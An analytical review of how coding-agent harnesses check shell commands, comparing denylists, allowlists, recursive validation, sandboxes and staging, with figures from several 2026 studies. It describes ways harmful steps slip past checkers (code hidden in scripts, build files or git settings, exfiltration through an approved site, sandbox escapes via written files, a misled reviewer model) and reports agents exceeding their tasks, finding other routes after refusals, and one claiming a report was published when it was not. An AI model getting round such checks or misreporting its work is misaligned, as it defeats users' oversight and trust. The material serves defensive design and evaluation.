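*ShellFuzzer* (2024), a paper on testing shell interpreters, reports that most shells follow at least part of the POSIX standard, but each adds its own variants and extensions. The paper also describes ABash, a tool that analyses Bash scripts without running them. ABash found bugs in real projects, but it does not guarantee soundness because the shell language is so dynamic.

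This obstacle is easier to overcome than it looks. *ShellFuzzer* also mentions Smoosh, an executable formal description of the POSIX shell language, which gives developers a precise reference to compare a shell with. A harness can also avoid the worst of the problem by refusing lines that contain expansions, or by starting the program directly without a shell. The checker then only has to read the arguments the same way the program does.

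### Code in files

A test runner executes whatever tests it finds in the project, so the same two-word command can run different code each time. Formal points out that a test is ordinary code, so an agent allowed to edit and run tests can in effect run any command. Some code-style checkers also run project code, because their configuration file is a program. Git can be affected too. *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) describes eight flaws in seven command-line agents that let a project's git settings name a program to run.

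Formal observes that such tools exist to execute code their users supply, and that their designers did not plan for a malicious developer.

A check that reads only the command text can't correctly classify every command as safe or dangerous. Suppose two projects use the same test command, but the tests are harmless in one project and delete the source code in the other. The text is identical, so the check gives the same verdict in both projects. It must therefore either allow the deletion or block the harmless tests.

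Wu and colleagues built 102 pairs of tasks, each with a dangerous task and a harmless twin. They hid the harmful step in a script, a build file, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. The safety model TS-Guard blocked the relevant command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and 8.8% of the harmless twins. Qwen3Guard, another safety model, blocked nothing in either group. When Wu and colleagues showed their own approval model only the command, 44.1% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, and the model blocked 52.0% of the twins. It was stricter than the other two models but not much better at distinguishing dangerous tasks from harmless ones.

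A checker can read the file as well as the command, as recursive validation requires. It then has to analyse a program in Python, JavaScript or another general-purpose language. If the file is a compiled program, there may be no source code to read. In one of Wu and colleagues' cases, the user asked the agent to run a compiled deployment tool, which deployed the project but also replaced a source file with a comment.

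### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, limits any such analysis. It applies to general-purpose programming languages, meaning those that can express any computation. If a property of what programs do holds for some programs in such a language and not for others, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether the property holds. Chen and Lin note that awk's language is general-purpose in this sense.

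Rice's theorem concerns the results a program computes, but the same reasoning applies to actions such as starting another program:

1. Suppose a checker could always tell whether an awk program will start another program.
2. Take any awk program *P* that only calculates. Write a new program that runs *P* to the end and then starts some other program.
3. The new program starts the other one if *P* finishes, and never does if *P* runs forever.
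4. The checker could therefore tell whether any calculation in awk finishes. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

A real computer has finite memory, so in theory someone could examine every state it can reach, but there are far too many states for this to help.

The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but a checker can still be right about a particular one. It can tell, for example, that an awk program that only adds up a column and prints the total starts no other program. The theorem also does not apply to a property if it is true of every program in the language or of none. No jq filter can start another program, so a checker can rule that out without analyzing the filter. Capability confinement makes the same true of awk by removing the interpreter's functions for starting other programs.

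### Refusing what the checker cannot prove safe

A checker can be sound despite Rice's theorem if it answers either "proved safe" or "not proved safe", and the harness refuses the command or asks the user when the answer is "not proved safe". The checker then only has to be right when it answers "proved safe".

The checker also refuses some harmless programs. It would refuse an awk script that calls system() to email an administrator, and one in which that call sits in a branch that never runs. Better analysis can reduce these refusals but can't eliminate them, because no algorithm can approve every harmless program while refusing every harmful one.

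The Linux kernel lets users load small programs into it through a system called eBPF. As *Keel* (2026) explains, a component called the verifier must first establish that each program uses memory safely, has bounded control flow and finishes on every input. Because the verifier approximates what a program does, it also rejects some safe programs, a tradeoff the kernel's design accepts.

*Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examines 72 changes that developers of popular eBPF projects made to get safe programs past the verifier. In 27 cases the developers had to break up a large program because it exceeded the verifier's internal limits, and in another project they split one program into seven. Many eBPF programs pass only if compiled with a particular optimisation setting.

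An agent can rewrite a refused command in seconds, so refusals may be less of a problem for agents than for kernel developers. But commands that rely on project code, such as those that run the tests, have no simpler form that would pass a strict check.

eBPF developers have also tried to reduce the refusals by attaching a mathematical proof of safety to a program, which the kernel then checks. *Keel* reports that this approach allows thousands of safe programs that the verifier had rejected. It also reports 13 previously unknown bugs in the proof checker, some of which could let unsafe programs through. The method was sound and the code that implemented it was not, which is the same gap that Claude Code's sed checks had on a much smaller scale.

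### ShellSieve's survey of denylists

In June 2026 Chen and Lin measured how often people's denylists miss something. They collected 1,709 denylists, with 13,332 rules in total, from projects on GitHub. Of the denylists, 1,000 were for Claude Code, 136 for Codex and 573 for OpenCode. Most of the projects were obscure, and only 11 had 1,000 stars or more.

Chen and Lin inferred what each list was meant to block, because nobody had asked its author. If a list blocked any command that performs a given file operation, they assumed that the author wanted to stop that operation. They called the list incomplete if the same machine had another command that could perform the operation and that no rule blocked. They considered seven operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting and copying a file, and changing its permissions or its owner.

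Their tool, ShellSieve, finds the missing commands in three stages:

1. A language model reads a command's documentation and proposes arguments that might perform one of the seven operations.
2. ShellSieve runs the proposal in a sandbox on a test file with known contents and checks the result. For reading, for example, the known text must appear in the command's output.
3. If the attempt fails, the model receives the error and tries again, up to five times.

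Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the denylists were incomplete, depending on the operation. The rate of incomplete denylists was above 44.4% for every operation at every level of popularity, and above 46.2% for every agent. To block file reading completely on the Debian Linux system that Chen and Lin used, a denylist would have needed 217 more commands on average. The average was 97 for writing, 54 for deleting and 3 for changing permissions.

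These figures are lower bounds, because the model can miss commands and ShellSieve counts only those that worked when it ran them. The survey also left out network access. However, some authors may have wanted only to stop the agent's usual mistakes, and a short list can do that well enough even if it is incomplete.

Chen and Lin also examined why denylists omit commands. Less widely used commands were generally more likely to be missing, which suggests that denylist authors didn't know about them. Commands that perform several of the seven operations got past a median of 664 denylists, compared with 281 for commands that perform one. Chen and Lin conclude that denylist authors deliberately leave out multi-purpose commands to keep their harmless uses available. That is plausible, but the medians don't establish it, because Chen and Lin count each command's successes across all seven operations.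 A command that performs more operations therefore has more lists it could get past, whatever the denylist authors intended.

Professional developers miss commands too. Claude Code's auto mode ignores broad allow rules for a list of programs. Chen and Lin found that this list lacked a standard interpreter present on every common Linux system, and they reported the omission to Anthropic. Anthropic had already written about this mechanism that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

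### From denylists to allowlists

These results apply only partly to allowlists. If an author forgets to list a command that reads files, a denylist lets it run, whereas an allowlist asks the user first. Under an allowlist, the 217 missing commands could therefore cause extra prompts, but none would run without approval.

The finding about multi-purpose commands also applies to allowlists, where it is arguably a bigger problem. People most want to permit commands that have many uses, and a rule that permits a command by name permits every use of it.

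Many allowlists also contain denylists of exceptions to the commands they approve, such as Claude Code's list for find. A missing entry in such a denylist leaves a gap, just as it would in a denylist of commands. A checker avoids this only if it allows nothing but approved programs, approved options for each program and approved constructs in each inner language.

### GuardFall's survey of agents

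In Ben Simon's study, also from June 2026, Adversa AI compared Continue with ten other open-source agents, and all ten others failed in some way. The tests used five kinds of command that do damage without looking like the usual destructive commands. Four exploit differences between the text a checker reads and the command Bash runs, and the fifth uses ordinary programs with destructive options.

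The figure of 10 out of 11 combines quite different results:

| Design | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns compared with the raw command | 3 | Nearly every test command got through |
| Patterns compared with the command after splitting it into words | 2 | Some got through: 2 of 13 in one agent, 4 of 18 in the other |
| No check of the text, only approval by the user | 3 | Protection ended when the user turned on automatic approval |
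| Container sandbox | 2 | Held by default, but failed once a documented setting turned the container off |
| Continue's evaluator | 1 | Passed in its default mode |

The sandboxed agents failed only without their sandbox, so their results are little evidence of whether checks can work. The three agents that relied on the user had no check to defeat. The evidence about command checking comes from the remaining six, and it supports the narrower conclusion that comparing patterns with raw text fails badly, splitting the text first helps a great deal, and Continue's recursive design helps more.

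Continue did much worse in its automatic mode, where 18 of 24 test commands ran or would have run. The list of forbidden commands stopped the other six. Ben Simon still calls Continue's evaluator "sound", but a check with known gaps is not sound by the usual definition.

The study mainly tested how well agents read shell syntax and provides little evidence about programs written in awk or SQL. Adversa is a security vendor with an interest in persuading companies that their agents are exposed, but Ben Simon recorded the version of each agent tested and published the test commands, so anyone can repeat the tests. The attacks worked only if the model followed the injected text and the user had turned on automatic approval or turned off the sandbox. Some results are already out of date because OpenCode has replaced its default parser.

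### Checking effects as they happen

Because it is difficult to predict what a command will do, Kim and colleagues' shell, FLOWSH, runs each command in a sandbox instead. It records which files the command reads and keeps the command's changes separate from the real files. Each file is labeled with who may see its contents and whether its source is trusted. A command takes on the restrictions of everything it has read. FLOWSH checks those restrictions before it sends anything over the network or saves the changes, and asks the user if it can't guarantee that the action is safe.

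This approach also covers a case that a perfect prediction of file and network access would miss. Fetching a page from a public website is usually acceptable, but not if the address contains confidential text, so the verdict depends on where the text in the address came from.

Kim and colleagues compared FLOWSH with a permissive sandbox that asked the user about every action it could not guarantee to be safe. On 17 office-style tasks, FLOWSH needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it needed 22.5 times fewer, and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower.

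FLOWSH is still subject to the trade-off that Rice's theorem imposes. It never examines a program's logic, so it has to treat everything a command has read as a possible influence on everything the command writes. It will therefore sometimes request approval for a harmless command that read a confidential file and used none of it. But it requests approval for far fewer commands than a sandbox that has to treat every accessible file as a possible influence.

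### The defenders' reply

Most people who build command checks don't claim that their checks are complete. Anthropic writes that its classifier "doesn't need to be flawless to be valuable", and compares it with running an agent that has no checks. Liu and colleagues present CARE as an addition to sandboxing, and VS Code describes automatic approval as a convenience. On this view, checks are worth having even if it can be proved that some dangerous command will always get through.

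The reply is strongest for accidents. Anthropic tuned its classifier mainly to catch honest mistakes and cases where the agent goes further than the user wanted. An agent that makes such a mistake will usually write the command in an ordinary form. Formal expects Claude Code to use a download tool directly far more often than to reach it through an obscure build option, but has found no good way to measure the difference. A check that recognises ordinary forms would therefore stop many accidents.

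A high detection rate on a fixed collection of commands is weak evidence that a check will stop deliberate attacks. An attacker who knows the rules and can influence the agent will choose commands that the check is likely to miss, and a form that works once will keep working until a developer fixes the check.

A checker that permits only a small set of programs, options and inner constructs can be complete for that set, because it refuses everything else. Neither Rice's theorem nor ShellSieve's results contradict this. It remains uncertain whether the set can be large enough for real work without the user having to approve dozens of commands a day, and whether developers can implement the checker without mistakes.

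### A test that could settle it

A useful test would begin with a public statement of which shell, programs, versions, options, and parts of awk or SQL the checker is meant to cover. Without this statement, a vendor can dismiss any failure as out of scope.

Testers would then generate a very large number of commands within that scope, run each one in a disposable container, and compare its effects with the checker's verdict. An approved command with a forbidden effect would refute the claim. ShellSieve already judges commands by their effects, and GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification* describes how to generate test suites for a command parser. But GitHub based that draft on the behaviour of its existing parser. Tests based on it can show that a second parser agrees with GitHub's but would not reveal a mistake that both share, so the tests have to use the real shell as the standard.

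The test would also need pairs like Wu and colleagues' twins to show whether the checker handles code in files, and a large sample of developers' everyday commands to count the harmless ones it refuses. Finally, it would need skilled attackers who know the rules and have time to adapt. Wu and colleagues' benchmarks included no such attackers, and GuardFall used a fixed set of techniques.

Passing every test would still leave some doubt. If 10,000 randomly generated commands produced no failure, the testers could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 0.03% for commands generated the same way, but an attacker would look for any failures that remain. Only a proof can rule those out, and it would have to cover the checker's code as well as its design. Such a proof seems within reach for a few programs and a small part of awk, because researchers have already formalised the POSIX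 shell language and the kernel's proof checker. A test runner executes whatever code a project contains, so the checker would have to refuse many harmless projects or leave the protection to a sandbox.

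## What each defence still permits and what it costs

People who agree that command checks will miss something still disagree about which defence to rely on. Each defence allows some harm and blocks some useful work, so the choice depends partly on which harms and restrictions a user is more willing to accept.

### One search in three versions

Suppose a user asks an agent to find all comments marked "TODO" in a project and summarise them. The agent proposes a command that searches the files and runs a small inner program on the matches. We can compare three versions with the same outer command but different inner programs. The first program counts the matches in each file and prints the totals, as the user intended. The second also deletes project files. The third also sends a private file from the project to a website that the user has approved for uploading reports.

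The entries in this table follow from how the defences work, not from a test.

| Defence | As intended | Deletes project files | Sends data to an approved site | Information the defence needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow rule for the outer command's name | Runs | Runs | Runs | The name |
| Recursive validation | Runs if the validator covers every part | Needs approval | Needs approval, unless the rules permit uploads to that site | Every program's options and every inner language |
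| Sandbox with a writable project and the site approved | Runs | Runs | Runs | The folders and sites the session needs |
| Sandbox with a read-only project and no network | Runs | Deletion fails | Upload fails | That this task only needs to read |
| Dedicated search tool with a fixed inner program | Runs | The agent can't request it | The agent can't request it | The kinds of search the agent will need |

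Recursive validation handles the deletion well, because a correct parse reveals a step that no rule permits. The upload is harder because, if the user has permitted uploads to the site, a correct parse reveals only a permitted program contacting a permitted address. The validator would also need a rule about whether this particular file may go there. Singh and Srinivasa (2026) write in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* that "destination authorization is not payload authorization". They note that a checker can inspect the contents of a structured request, while a sandbox can inspect only its destination. However, a checker may have no rule about contents, and theirs at first had none.

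The read-only sandbox stops both harmful versions without parsing anything. But it suits only this task, since an agent that goes on to fix the "TODO" items will need to write to files. A harness could choose a policy for each command, but it would then have the same problem as the checker, which is predicting which commands only read.

### Damage inside the allowed area

A sandbox permits the deletion because its policy lets programs change the project. Coding agents often delete files for good reasons, such as removing old build output, and a harmful deletion makes the same system call. The kernel receives the path and the type of operation, but not the user's reason for it.

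In *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, several participants described agents doing more than asked without leaving the permitted workspace. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of these, 207 described actual harm by an agent or a demonstrated attack, and 42% of those cases involved harm outside the project. Confining writes to the project would not have prevented the overwriting and deletion in the rest. People tend to report disasters, so these figures don't show how often agents cause damage.

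Claude Cowork offers a folder setting that permits reading and writing but not deletion. This would stop the second version of the search, but a program could still erase a file's contents by overwriting it. Overwriting was more common than deletion in Zhong and colleagues' cases, at 44% against 39%.

Codex keeps the project's git history read-only, so committed work should survive a deletion in the project folder, but uncommitted work may not. Zhong and colleagues found some permanent loss in 40% of the cases whose outcome was known.

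Their own remedy is YoloFS, which keeps an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and the changes in the other 3 stayed in staging, where the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time both with and without YoloFS, but needed less input from users with it. Wu and colleagues found no reduction in harm when they relied on the agent to reverse the damage, so the user's final review may be an important part of the design. Staging can't undo the sending of a file, so YoloFS also prompts the user before a program reads something sensitive.

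Files that an agent writes inside the sandbox can also cause harm later, when a program outside it uses them. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Pillar Security reported seven flaws of this general kind in July 2026, affecting Cursor, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Cursor and OpenAI then released fixes. Google rated the two Antigravity flaws as hard to exploit and did not patch them.

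Zed acknowledges a similar limit in its own sandbox. If a user builds the agent's code in an ordinary terminal, that code runs with the user's full permissions. Running builds and tests inside the sandbox too would close much of this gap, but the sandbox might then break more tasks.

### Data sent to an approved site

The third version of the search resembles a real flaw in Claude Cowork. The agent's virtual machine could contact only approved sites, which had to include Anthropic's own service because the product can't work without it. Anthropic reports that someone outside the company showed how a malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude upload other files to an attacker's account on that service. The proxy allowed the upload because its destination was on the approved list.

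The mistake was treating an approved site as harmless. Anthropic now regards each entry on the list as permission to use every function the site offers. To fix the problem, a proxy inside the virtual machine accepts requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry that session's credential. This works because Anthropic issues the credentials. A user who approves somebody else's file-sharing site usually has no equivalent way to tell accounts apart.

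Anthropic warns in its Claude Code documentation that any form of isolation that allows network access can leak data the agent can read. The safest policy is therefore to keep private files out of the sandbox, but this isn't possible for the source code the agent is working on.

### Approval rates and saved prompts

The 93% approval rate that Chen and Lin cite comes from Anthropic, which published it when introducing auto mode. A later Anthropic article attributes the figure to telemetry, usage data that the software collects. Neither publication gives the number of users or prompts behind it. In August 2026 Anthropic put the rate at 97%, without explaining the rise.

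Neither rate shows how many of the approved commands were dangerous. Anthropic points out that users refuse 3% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans. The gap suggests that users read some requests more closely than others, but people have more reasons to reject a plan than to refuse a routine test command. Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands is much better evidence of inattention.

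Smaller studies have similar findings. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 agent users said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure rather than trust.

Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* also promises fewer interactions but gives no figure.

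OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, April 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 needed approval to leave it. A second AI agent reviewed the 720 and refused 7. Codex found another way to continue in 4 of those cases, so only 3 interrupted a person. Sessions stopped for approval about 200 times less often than with manual approval. Permission rules would have allowed some of the 9,280 sandboxed actions anyway, so the sandbox alone saved fewer than 9,280 prompts.

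These reductions in prompts don't measure safety, since turning off every check would reduce prompts by 100%. If a user would refuse 7 of every 100 prompts and a sandbox removes 84 of the 100, it is unclear how many of the 7 it removed, or whether it blocked the harm in each of those cases.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that fewer prompts can come with weaker protection. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what they had asked. One group approved every action individually. Another first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The group with rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unwanted activity. Participants had set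 most of their rules to "ask", and a person approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, so the skipped prompts don't explain most of the difference. The tasks involved no shell commands, and developers might have done better.

Anthropic has published one comparison of harm in real use. Among Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

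### Maintenance

Rule tables take considerable work to write. Zhong and colleagues counted the default shell rules in several agents and found 122 rules in 5,600 lines of code for VS Code's Copilot, 120 in 4,700 lines for Codex, 10 in 800 lines for OpenCode, and none for Cursor. The tables also need upkeep that these counts don't measure, because developers have to revise them whenever a program gains a relevant option or someone finds one they missed. ShellSieve's results show that a table can be far behind.

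*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agent systems, ranks operating-system sandboxing among the features that take the most code, at several thousand lines. The developers of Pi, one of the eleven, decided against a sandbox, arguing that users could easily mistake a partial one for a security boundary. Cursor built a sandbox instead of a very detailed allowlist.

Rule tables and sandboxes also need different upkeep. A new option in awk may require a new rule but no change to a sandbox policy. The policy has to change when a task needs another folder or website, which is why Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance". Much of that work falls on users, while the vendor is mostly responsible for maintaining a rule table that ships with the product.

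Isolation can also make an agent harder to supervise. Companies that tried Claude Cowork found that their security software couldn't inspect activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but admits this is not the same as live monitoring.

Dedicated tools have no comparable published count of rules or code. A developer has to write and test a tool for each kind of request, which takes little work for a text search and a great deal for general programming. There are also no published figures for the hours a team spends each month on any of the three defences, so claims that one takes less time to maintain are based on judgement.

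### Tasks that stop working

A rule table interrupts commands that it doesn't cover or can't parse. It can still allow most safe commands, as CARE did when it blocked 3 of 329, but a strict validator would refuse many more.

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how operating-system restrictions affected 12 combinations of model and harness on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench. Under the strictest policy, agents had no administrator rights, could write only in a few folders, and could contact only 205 listed domains. Every combination succeeded less often and cost more to run. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by 7.1 percentage points, the smallest drop, but its cost rose by 167.3%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points, and its cost rose by 21.4%. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the policy forbade.

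On the other 82 tasks, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. A milder policy that only removed administrator rights accounted for most of that drop, lowering the rate to 66.9%. Developers usually run agents from an ordinary account, so their agents' success rates may already reflect much of this loss. The strictest policy still allowed more network access than Codex's default, which allows none without approval.

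Agents rarely gave up when the policy blocked them. More often they ran out of time or produced a wrong solution, and many of the extra costs came from building workarounds. The success rate fell mainly on the 32 tasks for which Davidovich and colleagues had to adapt or replace the benchmark's solution to comply with the policy, dropping from 70.3% to 54.5%. It barely changed on the 50 tasks whose original solution still worked. An organisation could therefore find out which work a proposed policy would disrupt by running known solutions under it.

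Davidovich and colleagues measured only how much work was lost to the restrictions, not how many attacks the restrictions would have stopped, so their figures can't show whether the protection justified the lost work.

In 41 of Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports, the sandbox was too strict for legitimate work, too permissive inside its limits, or both. Sandboxes blocked test suites, builds and access to graphics processors. When a command is blocked, some harnesses offer to rerun it without the sandbox, and repeated offers can lead users to turn the sandbox off.

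Dedicated tools fail more predictably, because an agent can't do anything their developers left out. There is some evidence about broader designs based on capabilities. Commey's broker, for example, completed only 4 of 7 longer workflows. No published test isolates how many ordinary coding tasks an agent would be unable to complete if it had dedicated tools and no shell.

### Combining the defences

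A checker and a sandbox can compensate for each other because they use different information. Singh and Srinivasa tested this on 18 tasks with planted instructions and 12 ordinary tasks, running each twice. Their checker examined proposed tool calls, and their sandbox had no network access. In two of the combined designs, a mediator program outside the sandbox sent the requests that the checker approved.

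| Design | Attack runs that did harm | Ordinary runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Checker | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Checker, sandbox and mediator | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, with a check for lines from secret files | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox prevented all the observed harm but also blocked every task that needed the network. The mediator made those tasks possible again, but some leaks returned because the checker had approved the destination without examining the contents. Searching for whole lines from secret files halved the remaining harm but missed a secret that the agent sent in a slightly different form. The test used one model and tasks that Singh and Srinivasa had written, so the overall pattern is more informative than the exact rates.

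They then had the mediator accept only one fixed public message. This blocked both attacks, but it also blocked both ordinary uploads because the agent had written a line break in another notation. Once the mediator accepted several notations, the ordinary uploads went through and the attacks still failed. Each time the first version refused, the agent claimed to have published the report, so users of such a design need a separate record of what was sent. The method wouldn't work for the "TODO" summary, since nobody knows its text in advance.

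How much a second layer adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the first. If *A* means that the checker misses a harmful action and *B* means that the sandbox permits it, the chance that both fail is

P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*)

Suppose, for illustration, that the checker misses 20% of harmful actions and the sandbox permits 10%. If the failures are independent, 2% get past both. If the checker misses every harmful action that the sandbox permits, 10% get past both, and the checker adds no protection beyond the sandbox.

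When defences share settings, their failures overlap. Claude Code merges its permission rules into the sandbox policy, so a mistake in the rules carries over to the sandbox. In the third version of the search, a checker and a proxy that use the same list of approved sites will both allow the upload.

Layers also overlap when they all refer difficult cases to the same person. A rule may prompt the user about an unknown command, a sandbox about an action outside its limits, and a proxy about an unfamiliar site. A user who approves nearly everything weakens all three. An automated reviewer isn't subject to fatigue, but it is a language model like the agent it reviews, and OpenAI's testers in some cases misled it into approving commands.

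The sandbox permits some harmful actions that Codex's reviewer never receives. If the search deletes project files, for example, the command doesn't need to leave the sandbox, so it isn't sent for review. Sending every sandboxed command to the reviewer would fix this, but in OpenAI's snapshot it would have meant reviewing 10,000 actions instead of 720. A recursive check on commands that can delete or overwrite files would add less work, and staging would give the user a chance to reverse what the check missed.
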